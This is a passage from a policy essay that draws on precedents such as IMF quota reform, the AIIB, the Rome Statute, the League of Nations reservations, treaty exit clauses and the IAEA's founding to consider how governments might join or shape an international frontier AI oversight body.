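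In return, Congress got the IMF to abolish an exception, created for Greece in 2010, that allowed very large loans to countries with doubtful debts. The IMF did so in January 2016. A high threshold thus let the blocking member demand a concession even for a reform that barely affected its own power.

The reforms at both institutions also had limited success. DIIS (2014), a Danish research institute, judged that they had substantially failed in their stated aim of matching votes to economic weight. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved another increase in quotas, but every member's quota was to grow by the same percentage, which left the balance of votes unchanged. *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) identifies the 2028 review as the next opportunity to shift votes. If that review succeeds in shifting them, the under-represented members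 will have waited eighteen years since the last agreement to do so.

### Britain and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China sought change both inside and outside the existing institutions. Chin and Gallagher (2025), in *China and the Global Economic Order*, describe it as largely following the rules of the IMF and World Bank for its first two decades as a member, then challenging them from within, and finally making new ones outside. China proposed the AIIB in October 2013, when the IMF reform had been waiting almost three years for Congress to approve it. The new bank may in turn have given Congress a reason to act, since American officials warned that the delay was pushing other countries towards Chinese institutions, though the timing alone does not prove this.

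The United States urged its allies not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain nevertheless announced on 12 March 2015 that it would apply to be a founding member, ahead of the 31 March deadline. An American official complained to the press about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy announced their own applications within a week, and the bank eventually had 57 founding members.

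British ministers said that joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank early would let them help shape its standards, and the bank came to resemble its older rivals in some respects. The Government of Canada's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* notes that it adopted the governance structures and practices of existing international lenders. It has an environmental and social framework, and in 2017 it adopted the other development banks' list of excluded companies and individuals. The three main rating agencies gave it their top credit rating.

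European founders probably deserve some credit for this, since their negotiators were present when governments completed the treaty that spring, but China had good reasons to make the same decision anyway. It had already recruited former World Bank staff to help design the bank. It also wanted the bank to borrow cheaply on international markets, where investors would have been wary of weak controls. The AIIB ran many of its first projects jointly with the World Bank and other lenders, under those lenders' safeguards, so even the United States had some indirect influence without joining.

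The distribution of power is a harder test, because China had power to lose. During the negotiations, Chinese officials reportedly offered to forgo a veto. But the final treaty gave China about 26% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which require 75%. These include amendments, increases in capital and the choice of president. A Chinese vice-minister said that new members might dilute this share. The bank has since grown to more than 100 members, but China still holds over a quarter of the votes, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026). Germany, South Korea and Australia each have stakes of only 3% to 5%.

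Britain joined a well-rated bank with respectable written standards when it became a member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It paid its subscription and caused some American irritation, but gave up little else. However, the other members cannot reform the bank against China's wishes. China's share of the votes is only slightly above the 25% blocking level, so the 2015 negotiations were the best time to push it below that level. Afterwards China could block any change in the threshold and any capital increase that would dilute its votes.

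### Canada's frozen membership

Canada joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in March 2018, too late to be a founder. In June 2023 Bob Pickard, the Canadian in charge of the bank's communications, resigned and said that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. The Canadian Press' *Canada halts activity at Asian development bank, looks to review its membership* (2023) reports that the bank called his allegations "categorically false". On the day Pickard resigned, Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, halted all government activity at the bank and ordered a review of Canada's membership.

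That December the government widened the review to cover the bank's investments, its management, its safeguards against forced labour and environmental damage, and its working culture. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada consulting with international partners to further review the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2023) mentions talks with Australia, Germany, Sweden and Britain. It also says Canada would stay suspended indefinitely and follow the bank through trusted partners that were still active shareholders.

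In October 2026 the finance minister's office said the review was still going on. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reports that the government has refused to publish the findings and has kept shares worth about US$159 million. There is no public sign that the freeze has changed how the bank works. Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese finance official, became its president in January 2026. A Chinese president was always likely at a bank that China founded and hosts, but Pickard takes the appointment as proof of his charges in *I Fled Beijing’s AIIB Alleging CCP Influence*. Guy Saint-Jacques, a former Canadian ambassador to China quoted by China Money Network, considers the bank well managed and in line with international standards, and asks whether Canadian companies get enough out of it.

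Canada had very little leverage. It held less than 1% of the votes, and the bank already had its capital. The government also published no list of changes that would bring it back, so the bank could not have met its conditions. By suspending its participation, Canada gave up its chance to argue and vote inside the bank. A joint suspension by Australia, Britain, Germany and Sweden would have put more pressure on the bank, which depends on such members for part of its reputation with investors. But those governments talked to Canada about its concerns and stayed active.

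The freeze did let Canada stop taking part without selling its shares or deciding for good whether to leave. That has some diplomatic value now that Prime Minister Mark Carney is trying to improve relations with Beijing. Jeff Mahon, a former Canadian official quoted by China Money Network, thinks Canada should ask for something in return if it resumes its membership. Any such concession would probably concern trade between the two countries and leave the bank's rules unchanged.

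Staying in can still be reasonable for a country with so little influence. Paul Cadario, a former World Bank manager, points out in The Logic's *Should Canada quit the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* that Canada has no seat on the boards of China's state-owned banks, which also finance projects abroad. A small vote at the AIIB at least lets Canada see some Chinese-backed lending. But this is an argument for accepting the terms as they are, and a government that makes it should not also promise to change them.

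### Repair at the speed of AI

Reform from inside has gone furthest when the governments able to block it kept what they valued most. The permanent members kept their vetoes when the Security Council grew, and the United States kept its veto when IMF quotas changed. Pressure from the members seeking change also mattered. The World Bank wanted money that Japan could have spent elsewhere, and both sides in the Cold War were competing for the votes and goodwill of newly independent states.

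Members have had less success winning changes by leaving than by threatening to leave. Lipscy notes that Brazil left the League of Nations in 1926, after failing to get a permanent seat on its council, and never returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 to speed up reform. Serious reform came only in 1999, even though the United States had been paying the largest share of the budget.

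An AI body would also have less time to amend its terms. Enlarging the Security Council took twenty months from the Assembly's vote to entry into force, and the IMF reform took sixty-one, while AI developers release new models every few months. Suppose a treaty requires developers to report any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after five years a developer could match a model trained at the limit with less than 1% of the computing power. A dangerous model could fall well below the reporting limit while governments were still ratifying a lower one.

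Technical limits belong in an annex that members can change by vote. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, works partly this way. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change normally binds all parties six months after the official notice, without new ratifications. An AI treaty could use the same method to update its limits on computing power, its tests and the list of incidents that developers must report.

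Governments would be less willing to put votes, seats or inspection powers in such an annex, because a low threshold that makes bad terms easier to repair also makes good ones easier to remove. In the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), where 18 of 38 members can sometimes pass a decision, other members could later vote away a safeguard that a country had won in the rules of procedure. A prospective member would do best if the treaty fixed the clauses it needs and left the ones it hopes to change to the members' ordinary decisions, though every other government will want the same for its own clauses.

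On Lipscy's argument, some AI bodies are also likely to be easier to reform than others. Many governments, companies and universities can provide training or computing power, so a member unhappy with WAICO's training could go elsewhere, which would give the organisation a reason to respond to complaints. Worldwide inspection of frontier AI is closer to crisis lending, because an inspectorate needs access to all the leading developers and a rival that covered half of them would be a poor substitute. The inspectorate's first rules would probably be the hardest to change later, so its founders should be stricter about them. A country that hosts leading developers would still have leverage, since it could withhold access.

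A scheduled review is not enough to overcome this. Article 109 set a date and the World Bank holds a review every five years, but in both cases the old rule continues if members disagree. Founders could reverse this default by making a disputed clause expire unless members vote to renew it. For example, a body could give its founders extra votes for four years and require a two-thirds vote to renew them, so the founders would have to persuade other members. Only the disputed clause should lapse, because if the whole body expired, a government that disliked inspections could end them by refusing to renew it.

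The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue are easier to change than any of these institutions. A General Assembly resolution created them, so the Assembly can change their terms by another vote, with no veto and no ratification. But it cannot give the panel access to an American laboratory, because a resolution does not oblige the United States or its companies to grant it.

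## Joining on conditions: signature, reservations and exit

A government that doubts it can repair a body from inside can limit what it commits to when it joins. It can sign the treaty without ratifying it, ratify with reservations, or insist on a right to withdraw. Signing needs nobody's approval, but a reservation often needs the other members' consent, and a right to withdraw usually has to be in the treaty before anyone joins.

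### Clinton's signature on the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The United States was one of seven countries that voted against it. The treaty was open for signature until 31 December 2000. Human Rights Watch (2000) pointed out that after that date a state could join only by accession, which binds it in a single step, so it could no longer sign without ratifying. It counted 136 signatures and 25 of the 60 ratifications needed to start the court. President Clinton had the treaty signed on the last day, three weeks before he left office.

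In *Statement on the Rome Treaty on the International Criminal Court*, Clinton (2000) said he still had concerns about "significant flaws" in the treaty. The main one was that the court would claim authority over people from states that had not ratified it. An American soldier accused of committing a war crime in a member country could face trial at the court even if the United States had not joined. Supporters of the court reply that any country may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and may delegate that power to an international court. Clinton wanted the United States to watch the court at work before deciding whether to accept its jurisdiction. He did not send the treaty to the Senate, and he advised his successor not to do so until the "fundamental concerns" had been met.

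He argued for signing anyway because the United States would then be able to influence how the court developed, and without a signature it would not. His own statement is evidence against the second claim. American negotiators at Rome had helped secure the rule that the prosecutor may act only if a suspect's own country is unwilling or unable to investigate, and after Rome they had helped make the definitions of the crimes more precise. They did both before the United States signed the treaty, because the commission that drafted the court's detailed rules was open to any state that had signed the conference's concluding record. They had not obtained an exemption for the personnel of non-members, and signing did not produce one.

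Signing also placed few obligations on the United States. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose lasts only until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did not have to fund the court, arrest anyone or hand anyone over. At home, the signature looked like a reversal. Schaefer (2001), in *Overturning Clinton's Midnight Action on the International Criminal Court*, complained that the administration had refused to sign for eighteen months because of the same flaws. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, promised that "this decision will not stand", according to USINFO's *Helms Opposes Clinton's Approval of the ICC Treaty* (2001). Other governments could therefore see that ratification was unlikely whatever they conceded, so they had little reason to concede more.

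The Bush administration ended the arrangement with a short letter on 6 May 2002, in which John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. Israel, Sudan and Russia later sent similar notices. In August 2002 Congress passed a law restricting cooperation with the court. In the law's findings, as published by vLex, Congress objected that the court could prosecute American forces without American consent, and that this might discourage the United States from joining peacekeeping missions.

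The United States then used pressure from outside the court to win some of what it had not won by signing. By threatening to veto UN peacekeeping missions, it got the Security Council to shield non-member states' peacekeepers from the court for a year. The Council renewed the exemption once, and it lapsed in 2004. The United States also persuaded about a hundred countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the court. In 2010 it attended the court's review conference in Kampala as an observer. The members agreed there that the court could not try nationals of non-member states for the crime of aggression unless the Security Council, where Washington has a veto, referred the case. That met Clinton's main objection for one crime, eight years after his successor had disowned the signature. The objection still stood for war crimes. In 2020 the court's judges authorised an investigation in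 Afghanistan that covered American personnel, though the prosecutor set that part aside the next year.

A signature therefore gives a government influence only where the body reserves its preparatory work for signatories. A government that has signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement but does not plan to ratify it soon should find out whether it will have any say in the rules of procedure, since the first three states to ratify could adopt them alone.

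### The Senate and the League of Nations

Clinton could not have ratified the Rome Statute with reservations, because it forbids them. In 1919 the US Senate tried to ratify the Treaty of Versailles with reservations. The first part of that treaty was the Covenant that founded the League of Nations.

President Wilson had already won some conditions by then. In March 1919, while governments were still drafting, 39 senators and senators-elect declared that they would not accept the League as proposed. Wilson took their complaints back to Paris. He reports in *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library) that the drafting commission accepted every American suggestion about the right to withdraw, domestic policy and Congress's power over war and peace. The other governments thought the text already implied these points and did not mind spelling them out. The changes went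 into the Covenant itself, so no government had to accept a special status for the United States.

They did not touch Article 10, in which members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against external aggression. Many senators feared that it would commit American troops to other countries' wars. In *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge*, Root, a former secretary of state, advised Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, to consent to the treaty but exclude that article.

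Lodge went further, proposing fourteen reservations, whose text is in Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*. The United States would have no duty under Article 10 unless Congress accepted it in each case. It alone would judge whether it had met its obligations before leaving, and Congress could give notice of withdrawal without the president. It would pay nothing that Congress had not approved. It would not be bound by any decision in which a member and its dominions together had cast more than one vote, a clause aimed at the British Empire's six votes. It would also withhold assent to Japan's gains in the Chinese province of Shandong.

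American ratification would take effect only once three of the four main allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) had accepted the reservations in an exchange of notes. The Senate adopted this requirement by 48 votes to 40, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70* (1919). Senator Joseph Robinson, a Democrat, said its only purpose was to make ratification difficult. But it also had a legitimate legal purpose, because under the practice of the time a reservation generally needed the other parties' consent. *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and League Covenant* records that the Covenant required invited neutral states to "accede without reservation", though that phrase did not apply to signatories such as the United States.

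Approval needed two thirds of the senators voting. The counts below come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* and Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*.

| Date | Version of the treaty | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 |
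| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 |

On the eve of the November votes, Wilson wrote that the reservations amounted to "nullification" and asked Democrats to reject them. They did, with the help of about a dozen senators who opposed the League in any form. Lodge's supporters then joined the same dozen to defeat the treaty without reservations, even though about four fifths of the Senate claimed to want some version of the treaty.

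By March, Lodge's side had softened the requirement that allies consent, so that an ally's silence would count as acceptance. Twenty-one Democrats defied Wilson and voted yes, while 23 obeyed him and voted no. If seven of those 23 had switched, the result would have been 56 to 28, exactly two thirds.

### Who caused the failure

The historian Thomas Bailey put most of the blame on Wilson. He argues in *Woodrow Wilson Wouldn't Yield* that a stroke in October 1919 made Wilson even more stubborn. When Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, suggested a compromise, Wilson answered, "Let Lodge compromise!" Yet Wilson had privately worked out reservations with Hitchcock that, in Bailey's judgement, differed only slightly from Lodge's.

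President Profiles' *Woodrow Wilson The treaty fight in the united states 1919 1920* spreads the blame more evenly, because Lodge would not compromise on Article 10. Robinson took the harsher view at the time that the reservations were a way to kill the treaty without admitting it. The Council on Foreign Relations leaves open whether Lodge acted in good faith. He certainly could not concede much. When he began secret talks with Democrats early in 1920, Senator William Borah, who opposed the League outright, threatened to have him replaced as Republican leader, and Lodge dropped the talks.

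The March vote counts against the harsher view, at least for that stage. The League's determined opponents voted against the treaty with the reservations attached, and they would hardly have done so if they had thought the reservations made it harmless or certain to fail abroad. Bailey also thinks that Wilson would have shelved the treaty even if the Senate had passed it in that form. By March 1920 Wilson was the one blocking conditional membership, though Lodge may have set out in 1919 to embarrass him.

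Wilson said the allies would refuse the conditions, but he never tested this. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Britain and France had indicated they would accept. But Egerton (1978), drawing on British archives in *Britain and the ‘Great Betrayal’*, thinks Britain would probably have acquiesced only while calling a conference to revise the Covenant and make all members' responsibilities equal. He also cites a French proposal of December 1919 to accept ten or eleven of the fourteen reservations if the Americans dropped the rest. The Spectator's *An American Transformation* considered the League doomed unless America joined, "whether unreservedly or on conditions", but would not give up the dominions' votes.

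So the allies would probably have admitted the United States on something close to Lodge's terms, and then asked to be released from the same duties themselves. Sponsors of an AI body would face this problem if a leading AI state joined but exempted its own laboratories from inspection, because its rivals could hardly accept inspections that it had refused.

American membership might not have saved the League. According to The New Republic's *Wilson, the Intransigent*, Bailey doubted that the United States would have supported the League enough in a crisis. If he was right, the reservation on Article 10 only made explicit how the United States would have behaved anyway.

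### When treaties forbid reservations

Under the Vienna Convention, the rules are now looser. A reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose, and other parties that don't object within twelve months are normally treated as having accepted it. But if the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept the reservation unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that wants to join an AI organisation on special terms should therefore expect the existing members to vote on them.

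The United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948 on the condition that it could leave. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, so Congress reserved a right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the year. The World Health Assembly accepted this. The Soviet Union and several allies had no such right when they walked out soon afterwards, and the WHO treated them as inactive members until they came back in the 1950s. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025.

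Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* notes that some treaties prohibit reservations, while others permit them only to certain clauses or under certain conditions. Prohibitions are common where the treaty is a package deal. The Law of the Sea convention traded navigation rights against control of resources, and a state that could exempt itself from one half would keep the other without giving anything in return. The WTO's founding agreement has a similar ban, as do the ozone treaties, where one country's exemption could undo other countries' cuts. Human rights treaties are usually more permissive, since one government's exemption does not directly reduce other governments' obligations to their own citizens.

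The Council of Europe's AI convention allows a single reservation, which lets federal states respect the division of powers between their central and regional governments. Its other flexibility is written into the text, such as the choice each party makes about private companies. A government that needs an exemption from a treaty of this kind has to get it during drafting.

### How common exit clauses are

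Helfer reports a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, who found exit clauses in 60% of 142 randomly chosen treaties. Nearly all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. In Koremenos's later, larger sample, the share was 70%. Treaties with a fixed duration are also common, and her work suggests that governments choose them when they are unsure who will gain from an agreement.

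Governments do use withdrawal clauses, but withdrawals tend to cluster in a small share of treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They involved only 191 treaties (3.5%), which averaged about eight withdrawals each.

An exit clause is most valuable to a member that others can outvote. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examined the founding texts of 264 international organisations.

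| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The pattern fits the theory that weak states ask for a way out when they lack a veto. It doesn't prove the theory, since founders choose the rules on exit and vetoes together, for reasons that are hard to observe.

Their model shows how much protection the clause gives. Suppose membership is worth 4 to a weak state, and the state would lose 3 in penalties and reputation if it left without a legal right to do so. With neither a veto nor an exit right, it could lose up to 7 from new policies the majority imposes, because it would then be at −3 whether it stayed or left. A free exit right limits the loss to 4, leaving the state no worse off than if it had never joined. A veto lets it keep all 4. An exit right thus protects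 a member from being trapped, but does not by itself secure any of the benefits it joined for. In practice, majorities rarely press their advantage so far, and they cannot know exactly when a member would leave.

### Why easy exit works both ways

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that can leave if things go badly will join more readily and may accept stricter duties. But every other member can leave too, and a country that expects its partners to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient has less reason to spend money on complying itself. Easy exit tends to attract more members but make each one's promise less reliable.

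Threatening to leave can also give members power, mostly if they are large states. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and returned in 1980, after members had changed some of the conduct it objected to. In the 1990s the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, which had special provisions for developing countries, and joined the WTO, whose agreements came as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept the package or lose the trade commitments of their two largest partners. A right to exit gives weak members some protection against a majority, but it also allows strong members to replace the whole organisation.

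Notice periods reduce the danger. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those requiring more than twelve months' notice. One explanation is that governments worry more about others leaving than about their own freedom to leave. This is plausible for pollution, where a country gains from its neighbours' efforts whether or not it makes any itself. However, the finding depends on only a dozen or so agreements, about 2% of those studied. Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred clauses like those they had signed before, so drafters of an AI treaty may avoid some disagreement by copying a familiar clause.

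A waiting period before members may give notice can instead give a country time to reverse a decision to leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred members from giving notice for the first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined within months. The delay gave American voters a chance to reverse the decision before it had done much damage, though it did not prevent the second withdrawal that Trump ordered in 2025.

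### When should a limit on frontier AI end?

Exit matters more in a treaty that restricts AI development, because a state that leaves may gain a dangerous lead. A permanent limit could also outlast its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks which conditions should loosen or end such a limit. He assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power used to train any model, that some less capable states remain outside, and that no signatory can physically stop another from breaking the cap.

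Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. He therefore proposes his own end conditions and grades them on four criteria, listed here in his order of importance. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Sovereignty is how free a state remains to follow its own judgement. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition has been met, and precedent means earlier treaties have used it successfully.

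| Condition for loosening or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
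| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning behind them is useful. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the years before then preparing to race. Someone who wants the limit to continue could stage an AI incident. If the limit ends only when a global project exists, any country the project needs can prolong the limit by not joining.

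Progress in safety comes closest to what matters, but it is hard to turn into a test. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. A treaty that had used the first result as its condition would have loosened the limit too early.

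Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for loosening the cap. If the parties cannot agree on its proposals within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began building one.

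The five-year term would make joining easier for a government that distrusts the first version of the rules. But it would also reward obstruction, because a party that wants the cap gone could reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. It might be better to continue the existing cap by default during the two extra years unless most of the parties vote to end it.

Four months' notice also looks short to the members left behind. Under a cap on training, a country could still own large data centres for running existing models, and it could switch them to training as soon as its notice expired, without building anything. The remaining members might want at least enough warning to negotiate or prepare a response. Finke says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

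An older solution to the problem of outsiders does not require anyone to leave the treaty. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits on warships if another power's shipbuilding threatened them, as long as they told one another how much they would add. The others could then add in proportion. An AI treaty could similarly raise its cap by a set amount on proof that an outsider had exceeded it, while keeping its inspectors and reporting rules.

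### Four conditions to ask for in writing

A hesitant government could ask for a review on a fixed date. The Rome Statute is a good precedent because it required the UN Secretary-General to convene a review conference seven years after the treaty took effect, and the conference met in Kampala a year after that date. The UN Charter's vaguer provision for a review has never led to a conference. The clause should therefore name the date and the person who must call the meeting.

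A seat formula would guarantee representation to states that meet a stated test. The seabed agreement of 1994 tied its seat for the largest economy to a single date, so the formula could not adjust to later changes. The International Labour Organization instead reserved places on its governing body for the states "of chief industrial importance". India protested when the first list left it out, and the League's Council ruled in its favour in 1922. A formula for AI would likewise need someone independent to apply it, as well as a measure that suits the government asking for it. Seats based on computing power would go first to the United States and China, while a measure that included the number of users would help India or Indonesia.

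No well-known treaty gives a member government the right to publish its dissent in the organisation's own reports. The nearest equivalents are the separate opinions that judges on the International Court of Justice may attach to a ruling, and the UN climate panel's rules, which allow reports to record differing views. A short dissent in the report would reach readers who never see a member's own statements. Sponsors lose no votes or money by granting this right, so it may be the easiest of the four to get. They would reasonably want a length limit and a rule that a dissent cannot delay a warning about a dangerous system.

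The last request is for a trigger that lets a member leave quickly. Arms-control treaties commonly permit withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk, and generally leave that judgment to the country itself. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. A trigger this loose protects a member that wants to leave but gives the others almost no assurance.

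A narrower trigger has less precedent but would suit an AI body better. For example, a member could leave on three months' notice instead of the usual year if the two leading AI states had not both ratified within three years, or if its contribution had risen above an agreed ceiling. The other members would know in advance what could make it leave and could try to prevent it.

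## Nuclear precedents for a frontier AI verification body

No AI body has inspectors yet, so governments can still ask for such conditions before anyone drafts a charter. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched an appeal at the United Nations that could lead to such a body. According to Anews, Støre compared the institution they proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's founders had to persuade sceptical governments to accept unequal terms, and they mostly succeeded. Some of the same governments were harder to win over to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which later relied on the agency's inspectors.

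### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency, and does not define the thresholds.

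Twenty-two leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission, endorsed it at the launch. The endorsers included many European governments and those of Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. By late November 32 countries had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing at the launch. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT was among the first endorsers.

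The United States does sign some AI declarations. eNCA reports that it signed the main statement of the Delhi summit in February, a day after Kratsios repeated its rejection of global governance there. The Call may have been harder to accept because it mentions an institution that verifies compliance. Britain has since moved a little closer. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November, the two governments promised more dialogue on making AI governance "complementary and interoperable", but did not commit to a new body.

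Supporters have been modest about what the Call can do. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says the country joined because the risks cross borders. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, report that when the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister what an appeal would change, he acknowledged its limits. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

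Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. As cash.ch reports, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

The nuclear record supports him on timing. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953. Its statute took effect in July 1957, and its inspectors made their first visit, to a small research reactor in Norway, in 1962. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. Enforcement also depends on the government concerned, which can't prosecute leading developers if its country has none.

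### Guterres's one-year goal

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres spoke at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN hosted with Barbados. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". He was more cautious at the closing press conference. According to dpa-AFX, the call from Bridgetown was for members to "begin discussions".

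The proposed framework is much weaker than the IAEA, because a government could endorse it without admitting any inspectors. Gill said before the summit that it would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming that one model would suit everyone.

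For poorer countries, the attraction is mostly practical help. In Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, Gill says that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund starting at about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the hosts' closing statement names no donors. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wanted more control. She complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and argued that a government buying an AI system should have the right to switch it off.

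Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and none appears to have followed by early December. President Macron of France suggested firmer pressure in a video message, saying that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a separate declaration he had sponsored that month. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the deadline.

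### How the IAEA's founders divided seats and inspections

The United States began drafting the IAEA's statute with seven countries that had nuclear technology or uranium: Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined in early 1956, bringing the group to twelve. That October, 81 countries approved the statute at a conference in New York.

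The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency gave technically advanced countries a privileged place on its Board of Governors, which makes most of the agency's decisions, but they defined "advanced" partly by region. The first Board had 23 members.

| Route to a seat | Seats | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced in atomic technology, including uranium production | 5 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
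| Most advanced in a region that none of the five represents | 5 | India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
| Other producers of nuclear raw materials | 2 | Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, in turn |
| Supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Varies |
| Election by all members | 10 | Varies |

In 1956 India was clearly South Asia's leader in nuclear technology, though it could not have claimed to be among the world's top five, and it has sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors ever since. The seat is not strictly permanent, because the outgoing Board decides each year which members are most advanced. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's place to Egypt, largely because of apartheid.

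Inspections caused a sharper dispute. The agency was supposed to supply nuclear material and equipment, and countries that accepted its help had to accept "safeguards", meaning accounts and inspections to show that they were not using it for weapons. Countries that needed no help did not have to accept inspections. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, told the conference that the burden would therefore fall on poorer countries. An advanced country could apply what it had learned from an agency project in an uninspected parallel programme.

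Bhabha also attacked a clause that let the agency take custody of surplus plutonium from reactors it supported. India planned to fuel later power stations with plutonium, so whoever held the stock would have had power over its economy. The conference softened the clause to let members keep what they needed for peaceful work, under continuing inspection, but did not change the basic inequality.

India ratified the statute in July 1957 anyway, probably because it gave up so little by joining. Membership did not open any of its own facilities to inspectors. India also had another source of help, since Canada had agreed in April 1956 to supply a research reactor in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. India could also use its seat on the Board to resist stricter rules, often with Soviet support. The first safeguards system, which the Board approved in 1961, covered only fairly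 small reactors.

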